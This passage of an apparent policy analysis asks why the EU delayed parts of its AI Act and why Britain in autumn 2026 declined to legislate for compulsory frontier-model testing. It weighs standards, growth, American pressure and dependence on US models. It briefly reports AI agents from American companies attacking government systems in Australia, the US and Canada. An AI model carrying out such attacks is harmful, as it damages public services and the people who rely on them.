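|---|---|---|
| Late standards | Delay only where standards are missing, and for about as long | The high-risk delay fits, the permanent changes do not |
| American pressure | Relief for general-purpose models and large platforms | Almost none |
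| Weak growth | Lower compliance costs throughout, some of them permanently | Fits, but does not explain why model developers got so little |
| DeepSeek, or a national champion | Relief for European developers of general-purpose models | Almost none |
| Less attention to catastrophe | Weaker safety duties for the most powerful models | None |
| Company lobbying | Relief on the points companies pressed hardest | The high-risk delay fits, the refusal to pause the general-purpose duties does not |

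Late standards and weak growth explain most of the omnibus. The late standards explain which duties the EU postponed and roughly for how long, and weak growth explains why it lightened other rules in the same law. American pressure explains little of the law's contents. It could have made the EU act with more urgency, but that is much harder to tell from outside.

Marco Perugini, an independent researcher, is more cautious in *Europe's regulatory double bind*. He accepts that the official reason has a documented basis. Most of the bodies that were to certify high-risk systems had not been appointed by summer 2026, and certification can take nine months to two years. But he thinks the order of events and the statements of American officials suggest that unreadiness was not the only cause of the delay, and he argues that public sources are not enough to determine how much outside pressure mattered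 by comparison.

He is right that nobody can say how much each of the two causes contributed. But the EU would probably have delayed the stand-alone duties without American pressure, because the standards were missing, several governments had been asking for more time since June 2025, and the alternative was to apply the law to companies that lacked the tools to follow it. It is less clear whether the delay would have been sixteen months or the twelve that France and Germany requested. It is even less clear whether the Commission would have withdrawn the Liability Directive without that pressure, because it gave only a brief reason and acted on the day of Vance's speech.

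The start of the stand-alone duties in December 2027 may test the influence of American pressure as well as the official reason for the delay. Perugini notes that a Section 301 investigation usually ends within a year, so if the United States opened one promptly after the Google fine, it would finish around the middle of 2027, a few months before the duties are due to start. The EU might then have to decide whether to let them begin on time while the United States threatened new tariffs.

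## Autumn 2026: warnings return and Britain still declines to require testing

Autumn 2026 is a rough test of whether public attention to catastrophic risk could, on its own, revive Britain's AI bill. The warnings were back in the news, this time alongside real incidents. Two other suspected causes of the bill's shelving had hardly changed: Britain still wanted faster growth and still got its most advanced models from abroad. If ministers had shelved the bill mainly because people stopped talking about catastrophe, they should now have taken it up again.

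### Why the warnings returned

The incidents involved AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a growing number of reports that agents made by American companies had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The Australian case was the Medicare breach that preceded Albanese's proposal for a safety regulator.

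People inside the companies also warned about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were failing to "act responsibly". Coxon believed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

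Polls from the same months show a worried public, at least in America. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent held that view and 8 per cent thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The evidence for allied countries is less direct. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* covered 32 countries and found people in Europe and North America more nervous than those in Asia and Latin America. These polls measure what people believe about AI, not how much they think about it, so the incidents and the reaction in Parliament are better evidence that attention had risen.

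### Burnham's first months

Britain also had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, worked from the Cabinet Office and attended cabinet. In mid-September a government spokesperson said that ministers "should not assume" existing rules would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A week later, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

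At Labour's conference that month, Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027, and to develop a "new global code" for its benefits and risks. Narayan said at the same conference that he did not want a law and was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

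John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position". Developers in Britain can lawfully train on licensed material, and those that use unlicensed material mainly risk a civil suit from the copyright owners. Narayan also misses the purpose of Labour's bill. Britain never expected to build the most dangerous models, and a British ban on training them would not stop an agent trained in California from being used against a British hospital.

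When Fortune asked Narayan about a former Anthropic researcher's warning, he said that the risks had grown and that countries must build up their defences, according to *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026). Three days later, in Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026), he wanted a middle course between "boomerism" and "doomerism".

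The measures he announced on 12 October were consistent with this position. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and that the government would urgently extend the work. Officials would plan how to respond if AI agents caused serious harm. The government would also explore hardware for checking developers' claims about their systems, and consider whether a cyber security bill already before the Lords could cover near misses and loss of control.

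In a speech that day, Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer an attack like Australia's (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026). He told developers that if they could not adequately control a system's risks, they should not release it (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). He also said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", but nothing he announced that day would have let him stop a release.

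### The clause in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose modestly, as helping the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would come later.

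Elle Smith, a critic of the clause, read it much more broadly. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), Smith argued that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run their own tests and penalise them if they refused. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have about one day to examine it.

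Both accounts can be right, since a clause meant for investigating incidents can still be worded broadly. Its reach will depend on the regulations. Burnham later acknowledged that the bill could be used to add requirements but did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. Even on Smith's reading, the power would depend on a model's use in an essential service, whereas Labour's original bill would have covered the most powerful models regardless of who used them. The Commons was still considering the Lords' changes on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

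### Parliament asks for more

Others in Parliament wanted to go further. In early September, peers called for a "kill switch", meaning emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The same month, Parliament's joint committee on human rights recommended a comprehensive AI law and a single independent body to oversee the technology. On 20 November, the government responded by stressing the role of existing regulators.

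Two days before that answer, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most developed case for a law, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of any legal power to examine a model or to restrict or halt its use. It suggests that several approaches may be needed together, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

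The committee praises the AI Security Institute but points out that it is not a regulator. Companies do not have to show the institute a model before release, report incidents to it, or act if its assessment is more negative than their own.

The committee argued that regulation would support growth. It cited OECD estimates that AI could raise British labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and argued that businesses and the public would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it. On this view growth depends on safety rules, much as von der Leyen had claimed for the AI Act in 2023. The committee was more precise about the possible gain than about whether a law would help to achieve it. Seven of its eleven members, including Byrne, belonged to the governing party and faced the same weak economy as the ministers who refused. Politicians who want growth can evidently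 favour either policy, depending on what they think is holding AI back.

### What Burnham offered instead

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other Commons committees. By then a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. The investigation was not finished, but he said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He also warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement, and called this "a dangerous tipping point". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he had asked the AI Security Institute to publish its letter briefing him on the risks.

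His main proposal was a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 to agree at its summit in November 2027. It would commit governments to four aims: people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. When asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that governments might have to begin some safeguards before the summit.

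| British measure, autumn 2026 | Would it force developers to submit models for testing? |
|---|---|
| Tests of new models by the AI Security Institute | No, developers cooperate voluntarily |
| Wider use of AI to find flaws in government software | No |
| AI clause in the cyber bill | Possibly, for models used in essential services, depending on later regulations |
| £500 million in the Budget for testing, cyber defence and protecting public services | No |
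| Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | No |
| Manchester Compact | Not directly, and not before November 2027 |

Most of these measures apply to the government itself, which is a reasonable place to start because a patched hospital system is safer whichever model is used to attack it. But Burnham put off a law for a reason similar to the one Twycross had given in July 2025, that any British law must fit a global approach, even though the prime minister, the AI minister and the level of public alarm had all changed since then.

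The G20 also includes the United States and China, so the Compact could fail, or pass only in a form as vague as the Delhi declaration. If it succeeded, it would, unlike any British law, apply in the countries where the leading developers are based.

### Reynolds and the fear of losing access

In a speech in Doha, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for AI developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. She compared the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year with the £80 million that Britain's AI Security Institute receives. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's fullest defence of its refusal to require testing.

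On 6 December a BBC interviewer asked Reynolds whether the government could change the law to force companies to submit their models for testing. He said this would be counterproductive. The most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, so no single country could solve the problem by passing a law. Britain would be worse off if it took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models", according to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026). Part of the harm would be to its security, because Britain needs advanced models to defend itself against attackers who use them, as *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) explains. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that Reynolds said people understandably wanted "emotionally satisfying" steps, but that it was "not as easy" as passing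 a law and seeing the risks go away.

This is a good argument against a British law to slow AI development. Such a law could not bind a laboratory in San Francisco, and Britain would suffer from any retaliation or withdrawal. The argument is weaker against a testing law, although Reynolds applied it to both. A testing law would set a condition for offering a model in Britain, not for building one, and countries can set such conditions on foreign products, as they do with medicines.

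The argument then depends on whether developers would stay away. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith treats this as evidence that regulation already reduces Britain's access to models. But the EU's rate is just four percentage points higher than Britain's, although the EU has binding duties for general-purpose models and Britain has none. Most releases reached both on time. The figures do not establish what caused any particular delay, and missing one model that could find flaws in the power grid might matter more than getting twenty others late. They still suggest that a testing law would be more likely to delay a few products than to cut Britain off.

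Developers' own behaviour also suggests that a general withdrawal was unlikely. Several were already letting the AI Security Institute test unreleased models, and in 2024 Kyle had described the planned law as no stricter than the voluntary code. Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, which proposed American legislation requiring risk assessments and outside testing. A company that asks for such rules at home would find it awkward to leave Britain over similar ones. Reynolds could answer that not every developer agrees with Amodei, and that companies may accept one set of tests in the United States but refuse to repeat them in 20 other countries. A British law could address the second objection by accepting adequate tests done elsewhere.

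Reynolds's last point was that Britain should build a "sovereign capability", a domestic AI industry that would make it less dependent on foreign models. French officials had used much the same reasoning to defend Mistral in 2023. Building such an industry may be sensible industrial policy, but it would take years and does not settle what to do about the models British hospitals and banks are using now. Narayan had meanwhile told Reuters that he would consider compulsory testing before deployment if it came to seem useful, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. The two ministers' positions are compatible only if Narayan expected the danger of losing access to shrink.

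### Dependence without a threat

EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports Reynolds's argument that Britain relies on systems built in America and should avoid measures that make them harder to get. This argument is evidence that dependence influenced British policy, a cause that is easy to confuse with pressure from Trump. A trade deal or a new president can remove a threat, but dependence can influence a minister even if nobody in Washington objects to a British law, because a company may decide that one mid-sized market is not worth the paperwork.

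Reynolds was speaking in public and may have cited access because it sounded more polite than tariffs. His explanation is still more credible than most public ones, partly because it was unflattering to admit that Britain needed foreign companies more than they needed Britain. Narayan had also told MPs in October that officials had spent weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" for the AI Security Institute to models before their release, which suggests that this access was at risk.

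Narayan meant early access for the institute's scientists, while Reynolds meant the whole country's access to finished products. Byrne's committee wants a law because early access now depends on developers' goodwill. Reynolds opposes one because a developer with less goodwill might hold back its products.

Narayan's statement also shows that the US government had become involved in who sees a model first. In June the Labour peer Baroness Alexander told the Lords that Trump had that week issued an executive order compelling developers to submit new frontier models for review (Parallel Parliament). Ministers still declined to write a British testing law, although, if her description is right, such a law would no longer have stood alone as it would have in early 2025.

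Dependence cannot be the whole explanation either. Britain relied on American models just as much in 2024, when Labour promised its bill, but losing access to them would have done less harm then. A delayed model in 2024 meant a longer wait for a chatbot. By late 2026, departments were using frontier AI to repair their own software while attackers used it to look for vulnerabilities. More capable models therefore made testing more important, but also made it riskier for ministers to annoy the companies that would be tested.

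### The Paris Call and the other allies

France also returned to AI safety. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

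The word "safety" was in the title, twenty-one months after the organisers of Macron's summit dropped its safety panels. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when a test is needed, much as British policy already does.

Of the governments that had turned away from new rules, Australia clearly reopened its decision when Albanese proposed safety mandates and a regulator. Agents had reportedly tried to hack a Canadian government website, and Canada signed the Paris Call, but the call does not oblige it to revive the bill that lapsed in January 2025. The EU had less to reconsider, because its rules for the most powerful models had stayed on schedule. It had postponed duties on hiring and credit tools, but fear of rogue agents is not an obvious reason to bring those forward.

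Australia and Britain both depend on American models, and both had seen agents attack government systems. Only Australia proposed binding rules, so dependence does not force a government to reject them. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent reached Australians' own health insurance system, while British ministers were mostly warning about a future attack. The Department for Work and Pensions was attacked in late November, but even that looked like the work of people using AI tools, which a law on testing models would address less directly.

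### What attention changed and what it did not

Three other changes make this test less reliable. Burnham was new, so some of the activity may reflect his own interests rather than public alarm. Trump had also softened a little. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", but in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China. On 19 November he was again telling foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", so any encouragement to allies lasted perhaps two weeks. Finally, some of the industry was now asking for restraint, so ministers had less lobbying to fear than in 2025. On 30 November, for example, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

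All three changes should have made it easier for Britain to pass a testing law, or at least no harder. A new prime minister could have dropped his predecessor's policy without embarrassment. The government still refused, so it is difficult to blame the refusal on low attention or Trump's threats alone, and Reynolds's explanation is more plausible than it would have been a year earlier. It is harder to explain what the government did do, since any of the changes might have led to the extra money and the cabinet committee. The evidence also covers barely three months. That was too little time to write a careful law, though the government could have promised one.

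Attention to AI safety did affect policy. Within about ten weeks of Burnham's conference speech, his government found £500 million, widened a bill that was nearly finished and made AI safety its main aim for the G20. Fading attention in 2024 and 2025 may well have let ministers leave the subject alone. But promises of a testing law in Britain do not seem to rise and fall with attention. Ministers declined to promise one at the height of the alarm in 2023, and Reynolds declined again in late 2026. Labour promised one in between, when it was in opposition and did not yet have to deal with the companies concerned.
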